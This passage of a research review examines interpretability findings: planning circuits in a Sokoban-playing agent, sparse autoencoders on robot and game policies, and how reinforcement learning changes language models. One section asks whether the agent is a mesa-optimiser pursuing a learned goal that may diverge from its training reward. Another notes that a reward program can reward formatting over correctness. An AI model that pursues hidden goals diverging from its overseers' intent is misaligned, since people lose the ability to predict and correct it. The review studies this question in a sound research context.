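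Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The first group is larger, but doing the same to random sets of 37 path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, so path channels matter more even when the number of channels is equal. The 10.5% drop is not negligible, however, and some of it may come from information that the account leaves out.

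They also edited the channels at 10,000 moments from the agent's play to change its next action. The table compares the results with the best-case scores of the earlier probes.

| What they edited | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
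| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box direction | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent direction | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least surprising, because those channels lie just before the output. They show how the network carries out its plan but are not evidence that it has one. The box-movement channels are better evidence of a plan, but they outperform the probe only slightly. The margins of error overlap, and the channels seem to have been tested on easier levels than the probes. The agent-movement channels clearly outperform their probe. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan without controlling behaviour, and the agent results support this much more strongly than the box results.

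They tested backtracking on a 20 × 20 level where one promising path ends at a wall. Normally the negative value at the wall weakens this path and the network finds another. When they forced the value to be positive, the planned path went straight through the wall. They repeated the edit at moments taken from 512 levels, when a planned path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The edit kept the path active in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as choosing between directions.

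Another test used boards much larger than the 10 × 10 training levels. The original output layers accept only one board size, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe that reads the next action. The network failed on a 40 × 40 level because its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares, so the researchers multiplied the hidden-state update kernels by 1.2, which let the agent solve the level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.2 worked and that the network got stuck in a loop at 1.4.

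In the invented grid, a kernel that passes on 80% of a value at each square would leave only 4% after 15 squares. Multiplying the kernel by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying it by 1.4 raises the share to 112%, so the signal grows as it travels and soon becomes hard to control. The repair is good evidence for the researchers' explanation of the failure because they used that explanation to work out which weights to change.

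Taufeeque and colleagues also examined four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random starts. An automatic method found 28 to 36 movement channels in each, along with similar extension kernels. The method is less reliable than inspection by hand. On the original network's movement channels, it agreed with the manual labels with an F1 score of 73.7%. They report the winner-takes-all pattern in the four additional networks too, though in one place they say only that "most" networks have it. In the original network, this pattern formed within the first 19 million steps, less than 1% of training.

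All five networks share the same design and play the same game, so studying them can't establish whether other designs learn the same algorithm. But networks of other designs also seem to form plans. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict future box directions with an F1 score of 84.5% from a convolutional network that has no memory and so has to compute its plan afresh at every step.

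### Does the agent search?

To count as searching, the network would also have to compare several plans. Bush and colleagues think their agent does something very close to this. Their maps show routes growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In some levels, the agent first forms a short route that would block another box and then replaces it with a longer one that works.

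They also built levels where a corridor has a box and a target at its far end, and a second target at its entrance, next to a second box. Pushing the second box onto the nearby target is tempting but seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without extra thinking time, but needed three thinking steps to do so with the longest. During those steps, the planned path grew back from the far end until it reached the entrance, and the agent then changed its plan for the second box.

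The corridor result shows that information about a distant obstacle takes time to affect the agent's current decision. A search would produce this pattern, but so would any process that spreads information one square at a time, so the result does not show that the network compares the values of different plans.

In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search. They had not found several plans represented at the same time, or a value attached to each plan. The thinking time a level required was only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. None of this rules out search, since the network could use a different search method or store the values in a form the researchers did not test.

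Their later work fills in some of what was missing by identifying the connections that determine which route is chosen when two are active at once. They also argue that a path channel's activation resembles the value of taking an action in a given state, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and both effects spread along the path.

One experiment suggests that this value is fairly crude. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, each two squares short of the target. One would have taken 13 steps when complete and the other 7. The network chose the longer route, apparently because its final stretch reached the target with a stronger signal. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter route was two, the network chose the shorter one. It normally prefers short routes because they connect sooner, not because it counts their steps.

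The agent seems to search for a route that works. It generates alternatives, weakens those that hit obstacles and selects one, which is more than the 2024 paper had found. But it compares the strength of signals, and there is no good evidence that these represent the total reward each plan would earn, so it would be too strong to say that it searches for the best route. Sokoban may give the agent little reason to learn to compare rewards, because every box has to reach a target anyway. A useful test would be to train an agent on a version where some targets are worth more than others. If the agent sometimes selected a route to a valuable target over one that connected sooner, the network would be comparing something closer to expected reward.

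### Does it have a goal of its own?

Part of the reason for studying this agent was to find mesa-optimisers, which are learned systems that themselves pursue a goal through internal reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019, and the concern is that the learned goal may differ from the one that training rewarded. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) for the research organisation FAR.AI, described the work as a first step towards detecting mesa-optimisers automatically, understanding their goals and changing them.

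In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have shown that there are mesa-optimisers that act in an environment. As evidence, they cite the agent's planning process and the value-like activations in its path channels. They say these values differ from the training reward, which penalises every step, because the activations don't represent route length. They consider this difference harmless.

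The planning half of this claim is well supported, because the agent constructs its plans during play and editing them changes what it does. The evidence for a separate internal goal is weaker. The network starts backward paths at targets, which training also rewarded, so these experiments, unlike the CoinRun experiments that moved the coin, cannot distinguish the agent's goal from the designers' goal.

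The missing step penalty doesn't settle the matter either. The network usually picks shorter routes because they connect sooner, so the mechanism largely produces the preference the penalty was meant to encourage. The network also has a value head, and a linear probe that reads the whole board can predict its output almost perfectly. Taufeeque and colleagues think the value head probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If they are right, the network estimates the penalty for a long route but does not use that estimate to choose a route.

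A direct test would be to change the kernels that start backward paths so that they respond to another kind of tile, while leaving the rest of the weights unchanged. If the agent then planned routes to those tiles, we could identify one part of the network that specifies the goal and another that pursues it. If its behaviour became incoherent, "goal" might only be a convenient description of the whole mechanism.

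How much this matters depends on how broadly one defines a mesa-optimiser. A system that builds plans towards targets meets a broad definition. If the definition requires a system to compare outcomes using a goal it represents internally, the agent is a borderline case, for the same reason that its search is a borderline case of search.

### Comparison with circuits in language models

Taufeeque and colleagues believe they have given the most detailed description so far of a network this complex. Language models are far larger, but the team argues that the algorithms researchers have explained in them tend to be simpler. Studies of toy arithmetic networks can be more thorough, though those networks do much less. In the image model InceptionV1, researchers labelled many features but explained the weights behind only a small part of the network.

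The closest comparison is probably a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. It explains many behaviours, including some planning, and together its explanations may cover more than the Sokoban account. But each explanation traces the model's response to one prompt, and a different prompt may involve different features and connections. An explanation from weights can apply to inputs that nobody has examined, because the weights stay the same, and the repair for the 40 × 40 level shows why this is useful.

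The Sokoban account may not explain the agent's behaviour on every input. The researchers averaged many kernels to obtain the clearest patterns, and individual kernels can be shifted or contain extra weights. They have no label for 21 channels. When they predicted each channel's activity from objects on the board and future moves, the correlation was 66.4% for box-movement channels and 50.8% for agent-movement channels. They regard these figures as lower bounds because such a simple prediction cannot capture rejected plans or gradual changes.

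Some behaviour also remains unexplained. The agent may push one box part of the way, work on another and then return to the first, and the account does not explain when it switches. Moving the agent one square can change its plan for no apparent reason. In one level described in the 2024 paper, the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

A demanding test of whether the account is complete would be to replace the learned kernels with handmade ones based on it, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curve detectors, and count how many levels the agent still solves. The drop in solve rate would measure how much of the agent's skill the account misses.

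DRC(3,3) is also easier to study than a language model. It keeps the layout of the board in its memory, its channels often have a single recognisable meaning, and the same kernels operate on every square, so a researcher can watch a plan spread across the board and look up the weights responsible. Language models have no equivalent board, and their features are often spread across many neurons. The Sokoban work shows how much researchers can explain in a favourable case, but it is weaker evidence that the same approach would work on a language model.

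## Sparse autoencoders on agent and robot policies

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate features that are spread across many neurons, without specifying the features in advance. Most of this research concerns language models, but they have also tried the method on a few game-playing agents and, more often, on robot controllers.

### The method and its loss

Let $x$ be a network's activations at one layer. An encoder turns them into a list of feature activations $z$, most of which are zero, and a decoder uses this list to rebuild $x$:

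$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a learned direction, and $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$. The list is usually several times longer than $x$, so there is room for more features than neurons. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features. The directions need a fixed length, or the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening $d$. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest activations.

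Suppose $x = (1.2, 1.6)$ and the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The decoder can rebuild $x$ exactly from 1.2 of the first and 1.6 of the second, or from 2 of the third. The activations add up to 2.8 with the first two directions and 2 with the third, so the penalty favours the third. Using the third direction is correct if the network represents one feature in that direction, but the penalty also favours it if the network represents two features that often occur together. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

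### From text to motor commands

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of unlabeled features. In a language model, a researcher can label a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most and looking for what they share. Early examples included features for DNA sequences and legal terms. Language models can also do the labeling. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write a short description based on up to 15 passages. Another model then uses the description to predict which of 100 new passages activate the feature.

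Researchers can also check a feature's label by strengthening the feature and reading the text the model then produces. Easy labeling and readable outputs helped sparse autoencoders spread from small transformers to models as large as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder with robots. A motor command, such as a small movement of the gripper, is not a word, and a change in one command means little by itself because picking up a bowl takes many correct commands in a row. To find out what a feature does, researchers have to edit it, let the robot attempt the whole task, and repeat this many times.

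Researchers have used several substitutes for text, including records of game moves, labels that a simulator supplies for every frame, turning points in the path of a robot's arm, and descriptions of video clips written by a vision-language model.

### Two game-playing agents

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the last recurrent layer of their Sokoban agent, which had learned from reward alone. The autoencoder allowed only eight features to be active at a time. Some features were active when the agent was about to move in a particular direction, but individual channels already represented the same moves. The researchers used F1 scores to compare how well the features and the channels identified the agent's next action.

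| Next action | Single channel | Autoencoder feature | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 91.7% | 84.1% | 91.7% |
| Down | 88.8% | 87.6% | 91.9% |
| Left | 85.1% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
| Right | 91.7% | 85.8% | 92.2% |

Autoencoder features were correct 94% to 98% of the time when active, but they missed 21% to 37% of the moves. Three other interpretable features were also visible in single channels. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that probes and sparse autoencoders were not enough to reverse-engineer the network, and the later explanation came from its path channels and weights. This is a poor result for the method, but the autoencoders also had little to disentangle, because the network's features already corresponded to channels.

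Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The player sorts objects into four buckets and learns only whether each move is accepted. Each episode uses one of two rules, and no shape belongs in the same bucket under both. Circles, for example, belong in bucket 0 under the first rule and bucket 1 under the second. A single move therefore reveals which rule applies.

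The agent is a six-layer transformer. It first learned to imitate successful moves from a script, mainly so that it would produce valid moves, and then trained on reward with an actor-critic method. In the episodes that Tan and colleagues show, it tries one rule and switches to the other after a rejection. Its weights are fixed by then, so it must be using the record of earlier moves.

Tan and colleagues added a third term to the autoencoder's loss:

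$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_j z_j + \alpha \lVert G(z) - \ell \rVert^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the agent's list of action scores and $G$ is a linear function that predicts them from the features. This encourages the autoencoder to keep information about the agent's choice.

For each shape and bucket, they selected the features that were right at least 80% of the time when active. At least one selected feature was active in 78.5% of decisions involving a given shape and in all decisions involving a given bucket. However, the errors of many features add up, so when any of the features selected for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time on average.

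The perfect score for buckets is not very surprising, because the bucket is part of the agent's output and the third term trained the features to predict that output. A more interesting result is that one feature is active when the agent starts an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeds about half the time, as expected if the agent is testing a rule. But Tan and colleagues did not edit the features or compare them with random ones. A useful next step would be to switch off the features that become active after a rejection and see whether the agent keeps following the wrong rule.

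### Robot policies trained by imitation

Most of the recent work is on vision-language-action policies. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and outputs each movement as seven tokens, much as a language model outputs words. π0.5 has a vision-language backbone and a separate network, the action expert, which produces several movements at once. Developers train such policies to imitate expert demonstrations. The robot policies discussed below did not learn from reward, so their features don't show what a network learns from reward.

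Häon, Stocking and colleagues steered policies of this kind in *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*. They avoided sparse autoencoders because these need a lot of data, which is scarce in robotics. Instead, they used the feed-forward layers of the transformer, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

The vectors $w_i$ are fixed, and the input determines their weights $f_i(x)$. Because the policy began as a vision-language model, researchers can still pass each vector through the output head and see which words it promotes. In a sample from π0, an earlier model than π0.5, vectors with a recognisable theme were about as common after robot training as before it. Researchers can therefore still label parts of these policies with words, although the final output is a movement.

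Häon and colleagues then picked groups of vectors related to "fast" and "slow" and held their weights at a constant value. In ten simulated tasks, OpenVLA moved the gripper 27.73% further on average with the "fast" group than with the "slow" one. The two groups therefore have different effects, but this comparison can't show whether the "fast" group sped the arm up or the "slow" group slowed it down. In another test, vectors related to "up" had far more effect in late layers than in early ones.

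### Features tied to events

Jin and colleagues used events in the robot's movement to decide which autoencoder features to test. They ran OpenVLA and π0.5 on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. They then reduced each gripper path to the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, stayed close to the original path, which left about four to seven points per attempt. They grouped similar points by camera image, robot state and progress through the task, and kept the groups that recurred in at least half of the attempts. Many corresponded to events such as a grasp or a release. Features scored highly if their activity spiked or changed level at these events.

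Before editing any features, the researchers replaced the policy's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance, yet the success rate dropped from 68.0% to 0%. The drop was smallest at layer 31, the last layer, where the success rate fell to 34.8%. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 possible values, so a small error can change the choice, and such errors build up over an attempt. π0.5 produces continuous movements, and its success rate stayed above 95%.

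When they edited a feature, Jin and colleagues therefore added only the *change* in the reconstruction to the original activations:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z)$$

$\mathrm{Dec}$ is the decoder, and $z'$ is the list of features after the edit. The edit left the autoencoder's reconstruction error unchanged. They then set one feature at a time to zero and averaged the success rates over the top few features from each ranking.

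| Part of the policy | No edit | Features tied to events | Features most active during the task | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |

The OpenVLA result supports the use of events. Removing the most active features did little harm, so the larger drop for event features isn't simply due to how active they are. In the action expert, removing almost any strongly active feature makes the attempt fail, and event features have no special role. The edits to OpenVLA lowered success on other tasks about as much as on the task for which the researchers had selected the features.

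Success rates also don't show changes in how the robot moves. When Jin and colleagues amplified single features in the action expert, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task and 7.2 cm higher in another, and it still succeeded every time. But the feature that produced the 6.1 cm increase came from the random sample, so finding it did not require the event ranking. On a physical robot told to approach chips of one colour, suppressing selected features in a late layer left the arm further from the correct chips, but Jin and colleagues could not reliably control which colour it approached.

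### Predicting and explaining failures

Sparse features might also help detect when a robot is about to fail. Researchers usually measure such a detector's performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher predicted risk of failure than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at ten long tasks, and 51.6% of the attempts succeeded. They trained a simple classifier to predict the outcome from recent activations, using either raw activations or autoencoder features. The classifier scored 0.80 with raw activations and 0.81 with the features, so the autoencoder kept the information needed for prediction but barely improved the result.

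To test whether warnings came early enough to help, Rogers and colleagues restored saved simulator states and reran the policy from each one. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which the policy's estimated chance of success stayed at or below 10%. Before this point, the features scored 0.71 and the raw activations 0.65, with widely overlapping margins of error. A sensitive alarm caught 88% of failures in time but went off in 64% of successful attempts. A stricter alarm caught 33% of failures, with 14% false alarms.

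Some of this may come from recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy but 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove. The activations came from the camera image. The main baseline predicts the most common outcome at each time step, regardless of the task. A baseline that used each task's average success rate would be a better test.

Some individual features still corresponded to recognisable problems. Of the 30 attempts that most activated feature 480, 29 failed, across four tasks. The feature was highly active when the robot stood almost still near its target. Rogers and colleagues had a vision-language model describe such features from video, then tested the descriptions on new clips. The average score was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they shuffled the descriptions. But some descriptions were poor, and one scored much lower than its shuffled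 control.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used stricter rules for labeling features. They used a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", which the simulator could mark in every frame. They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, and this also held in new episodes. The feature could still miss most occurrences of the concept, because it only had to be active in 5% of them.

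Swann and colleagues had earlier found that most autoencoder features in these policies were memorised, meaning they responded to only a few episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging all the tokens in a frame before training the autoencoder. They encoded each token separately and found that many features' names still described what the features responded to in new episodes of OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA.

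They then held named features at a high value while OpenVLA controlled the simulated arm. For 12 of 14 directions of movement, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random directions had almost no effect. In π0.5, the same kind of edit had the opposite effect. Holding a feature for movement along the positive x-axis at a high value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Directions from probes trained on labels also had the opposite effect, so the autoencoder didn't cause the reversal. A feature's effect can therefore differ from what its label suggests, even when the label correctly describes when the feature is active.

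For detecting failures, the named features did about as well as the full activations. The table gives AUROC for both.

| Policy and task | Named features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| π0.5, physical robot, stove | 0.70 | 0.74 |
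| π0.5, physical robot, cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On the physical robot, the margins of error for both methods include chance performance. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in each attempt showed the failure. Other detectors built on the named features scored higher, at 0.84 and 0.70, but these were the best of several that Ahmed and colleagues had planned in advance.

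The main advantage of named features should be that they help explain failures. A language model turned the record of active features into a short diagnosis, such as that the policy had decided to close the gripper before it represented the bowl as within reach. With OpenVLA, it identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases, while a mechanical rule applied to the same record got 16 right. The labels describe parts of the robot's behaviour fairly well, but they don't yet reliably explain why it fails.

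### Do they beat random features?

All these studies assume that training an autoencoder uncovers meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues first tested this assumption on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

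They then trained autoencoders on the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3. One version had its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another had its encoder fixed at random values. In a third, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values.

The third version came close to normal autoencoders on every measure. Its features were almost as easy to label, with a score of 0.88 compared with 0.90, and it did as well or better on a test of editing facts. But calling this version random is generous, because its directions could still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can consist of 0.8 of the old direction plus 0.6 of an orthogonal one.

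The fully random decoder matched a trained autoencoder at finding single features that predict a concept, with both scoring 0.70 in one comparison. Among tens of thousands of features, some will fit a concept by chance. The random decoder did clearly worse at editing facts, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 compared with about 0.73, and at reconstruction, explaining 58% of the variance compared with 85%. Training seems to improve these autoencoders, but good scores are weak evidence that they have found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself.

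The benchmarks also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard benchmark collection for language models. Scores on two of them could get worse as an autoencoder trained. Even the most reliable measure, which tests whether a few features can predict a concept across 113 datasets, was poor at distinguishing similar autoencoders. For several measures, retraining with a different random seed changed which autoencoder variant scored best.

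The robot studies mostly avoid these benchmarks. They can compare features with a simulator's records and measure how far a robot arm moves, which is more direct than asking a language model to judge a label. But among thousands of features, some can match well by chance, so these studies need random controls too.

Ahmed and colleagues come closest to providing these controls. They applied their naming rule to raw activations, random directions and shuffled labels, and for OpenVLA also to individual neurons and to an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of the policy. None of these controls produced a valid name for OpenVLA. The autoencoders' advantage was smaller for LingBot-VLA on a bell-pressing task, where two autoencoders with different random starts yielded 16 and 23 named concepts, compared with up to 14 for raw activations and 12 for random directions. These controls show that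 the names depend on the policy's training and that arbitrary directions usually do worse. They don't include an autoencoder with a random decoder and a trained encoder, which did well at predicting concepts in language models.

Jin and colleagues drew their random features from a fully trained autoencoder, so this comparison tests the feature ranking but not the autoencoder itself. They also compared their edits with equally large edits along other directions, which controls for the size of an edit but doesn't test whether training the decoder matters. Rogers and colleagues used raw activations and shuffled descriptions as controls. Raw activations predict failure well enough that an autoencoder is hardly necessary for that task.

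As a control, Ahmed and colleagues could train an autoencoder with a random decoder on the same recordings, then apply the same naming rule and edits. This missing control would take little work compared with running the robots. If the names still fit its features in new episodes and the edits moved the arm just as reliably, the original results would support the naming procedure more than the learned features. The Sokoban agent would allow a more direct test, because researchers already know what many of its channels represent. They could mix the channels with a random rotation, so that no feature lined up with a single activation value, and count how many of the original channels each autoencoder recovered.

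## What reinforcement learning changes inside language models

The Sokoban agent started with random weights, so its planning must have come from reward. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, which makes it harder to tell what the reward contributed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a routine stage of modern training, so this difficulty now applies to many models.

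Developers also give language models tools, such as a web browser. The model then chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, much as a maze agent does. Language models and game-playing agents still have different training histories, but their behavior is becoming more similar.

### Preferences and checkable answers

In training on human preferences, people compare responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. Its score becomes the reward. Training on checkable outcomes, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, computes the reward with a program instead. For example, the program may compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or run the model's code against tests.

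A reward model is itself a large network, so nobody trying to explain the trained model can list everything that was rewarded. A checking program is usually short enough to read, so researchers can know what it rewards almost as well as they do with CoinRun. But the program can still reward something its designer considered a detail, such as the tags around an answer.

### How many weights change

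*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examined ten language models and seven training algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Training changed only 5% to 30% of the weights and left the rest effectively as they were.

The changed weights were spread over nearly all the weight matrices, and the update to almost every matrix was nearly full-rank, which means that it could affect the matrix's output in almost every direction. An update can do this even if it changes few weights. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix changes 0.1% of its weights but can alter its response to any input.

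Training runs with different random seeds, data or algorithms changed many of the same weights, far more than expected by chance. The starting model therefore seems to strongly influence which weights change.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples, may change more of its weights than reinforcement learning does. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 70% to 95% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, but only about 5% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. These figures count a weight as unchanged if it stays within a tolerance, so they partly depend on the tolerance the researchers chose.

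The difference may arise because a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own outputs, not because of reward. The model already assigns these outputs fairly high probability, so training may need to change it less. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) cites work on sparse updates in on-policy distillation, where a model also trains on its own outputs but learns from a teacher model. If those updates are sparse for the same reason, training on the model's own outputs matters more than reward does.

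Counting weights cannot settle whether training created a mechanism or strengthened an old one, because a few changed weights could do either.

### The same features before and after training

Du and colleagues compared activations instead. Two sparse autoencoders trained separately on two versions of a model have no common numbering, so feature 12 in one need not correspond to feature 12 in the other. Du and colleagues therefore trained a single autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all its later checkpoints, then froze it. For each feature $f$ they measured the drift

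$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0)$$

The bar denotes the feature's average activation, so the drift compares the last checkpoint, $T$, with the starting model, 0.

Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer model already trained to follow instructions. They trained it on maths problems with GRPO for 600 steps, rewarding it only when the answer was both correct and inside a required wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags.

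About ten features changed substantially. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. Training strengthened features for arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the start of a new paragraph or step. It weakened features for the objects and units in the problem and for connecting phrases. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

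To separate formatting from reasoning, Du and colleagues scored the answers with and without requiring the wrapper. They also steered the starting model by adding the directions of the strengthened features at layer 27.

| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Used the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before training, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
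| After training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Training more than tripled the score it rewarded, but the share of correct answers in any format rose by only 3.3 percentage points. That increase is well within the margin of error for a test of about 120 problems, the size implied by the published intervals. In one example, the starting model correctly got 7 but left out the wrapper, while the trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included the wrapper.

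Steering reproduced this effect, but steering along random directions did not produce the same peak. According to the abstract, steering recovered around 80% of the gain. The paper does not derive this figure, and its table shows a slightly larger gain from steering than from training. Doubling the steering strength reduced the rewarded score to zero.

Longer training did improve the answers. After another 2,000 steps, 40.8% were correct regardless of format, compared with 30.0% for the starting model in that test. The further-trained model used the wrapper in 98.3% of its answers.

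### New mechanisms or old ones?

An improvement in accuracy could still come from solutions that the model already produced occasionally. Du and colleagues took 29 school-level word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed when it always chose the most probable token, but solved after reinforcement learning. They sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model before this training. Overall, 23.5% of the samples were correct, and every problem had at least one correct answer.

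This supports the view that training made existing solutions more likely. But 29 fairly easy problems are a small test, and a model given 64 attempts can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning. Du and colleagues also cite conflicting results from other groups, some of which found that prolonged training lets models solve problems they could not solve before.

Putting worked examples in the prompt gives another estimate of how much the model could already do before reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, the source of the word problems, examples raised its accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after reinforcement learning. Examples therefore recovered nearly all of the gain on GSM8K but only slightly more than a third of it on MATH-500.

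Du and colleagues also identified a set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Switching them off lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while switching off formatting features changed it by less than one point. The arithmetic features were already active in the starting model when it got an answer right, but forcing them to be active in that model recovered only about 6 of the roughly 34 points gained through training. They stayed active throughout the answer in the trained model but gradually faded in the starting model.

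Training therefore seems to have changed how the model sustains features it already had. Whether that counts as a new mechanism depends on what sustains them, which Du and colleagues did not trace. In the Sokoban agent, the kernels that extend a path provided the corresponding explanation, which a list of path channels alone would not have revealed.

The autoencoder also explained less than half of the variance in the activations, so the unexplained part could contain a new feature. Du and colleagues describe a synthetic benchmark for detecting new features but report no results from it. They found similar formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, though their causal tests on those models were inconclusive. Reweighting is clearly the better-supported explanation for short training runs on small models, but there is much less evidence for long runs and hard problems.

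### Tracing a correct answer to activations

Reinforcement learning also provides a way to study a finished model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, use the policy gradient to score activations instead of updating weights. Their integrated policy gradient averages it along a line from zero to the actual activations, as Hilton and colleagues did with ordinary gradients in CoinRun:

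$$\text{IPG}(i) = \sum_t h_{t,i} \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left[ A_t \, \frac{\partial}{\partial h_{t,i}} \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\, \alpha h_t) \right] d\alpha$$

Here $h_{t,i}$ is activation $i$ when the model writes token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ is positive if the whole attempt did better than average. Suppose an activation is 2 and the averaged gradient of the log-probability is 0.1. In a successful attempt with an advantage of 1, this adds 0.2 to the activation's score, and in a failed attempt with an advantage of −1, it subtracts 0.2. Because the advantage depends on the whole attempt, the method can credit an activation early in an answer for a result hundreds of tokens later.

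Li and colleagues tested the method mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Switching off the highest-scoring features reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, while switching off random features reduced it to 59.8%. Performance on open-ended instructions fell by only 1.3 points. Amplifying the highest-scoring neurons raised MATH-500 accuracy only from 63.0% to 65.8%. The method is thus much better at finding parts the model needs than parts that improve it.

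This study did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning. Its closest experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which learned by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model. Amplifying neurons that Li and colleagues had found in the Qwen model raised the distilled model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.6% to 63.8%. They conclude that distillation preserves and amplifies the original mechanisms. The result offers some support for the claim that distillation preserves them, although they report no comparison with random neurons. It doesn't show that distillation amplifies them, because the gain was about the same size as in the Qwen model. Since distillation is a form of imitation, the experiment reveals little about the effect of reward.

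### Reward predictions without reward training

Some quantities from classical reinforcement learning may appear in a language model even without such training. A temporal-difference error is the gap between successive predictions of reward:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v(S_{t+1}) - v(S_t)$$

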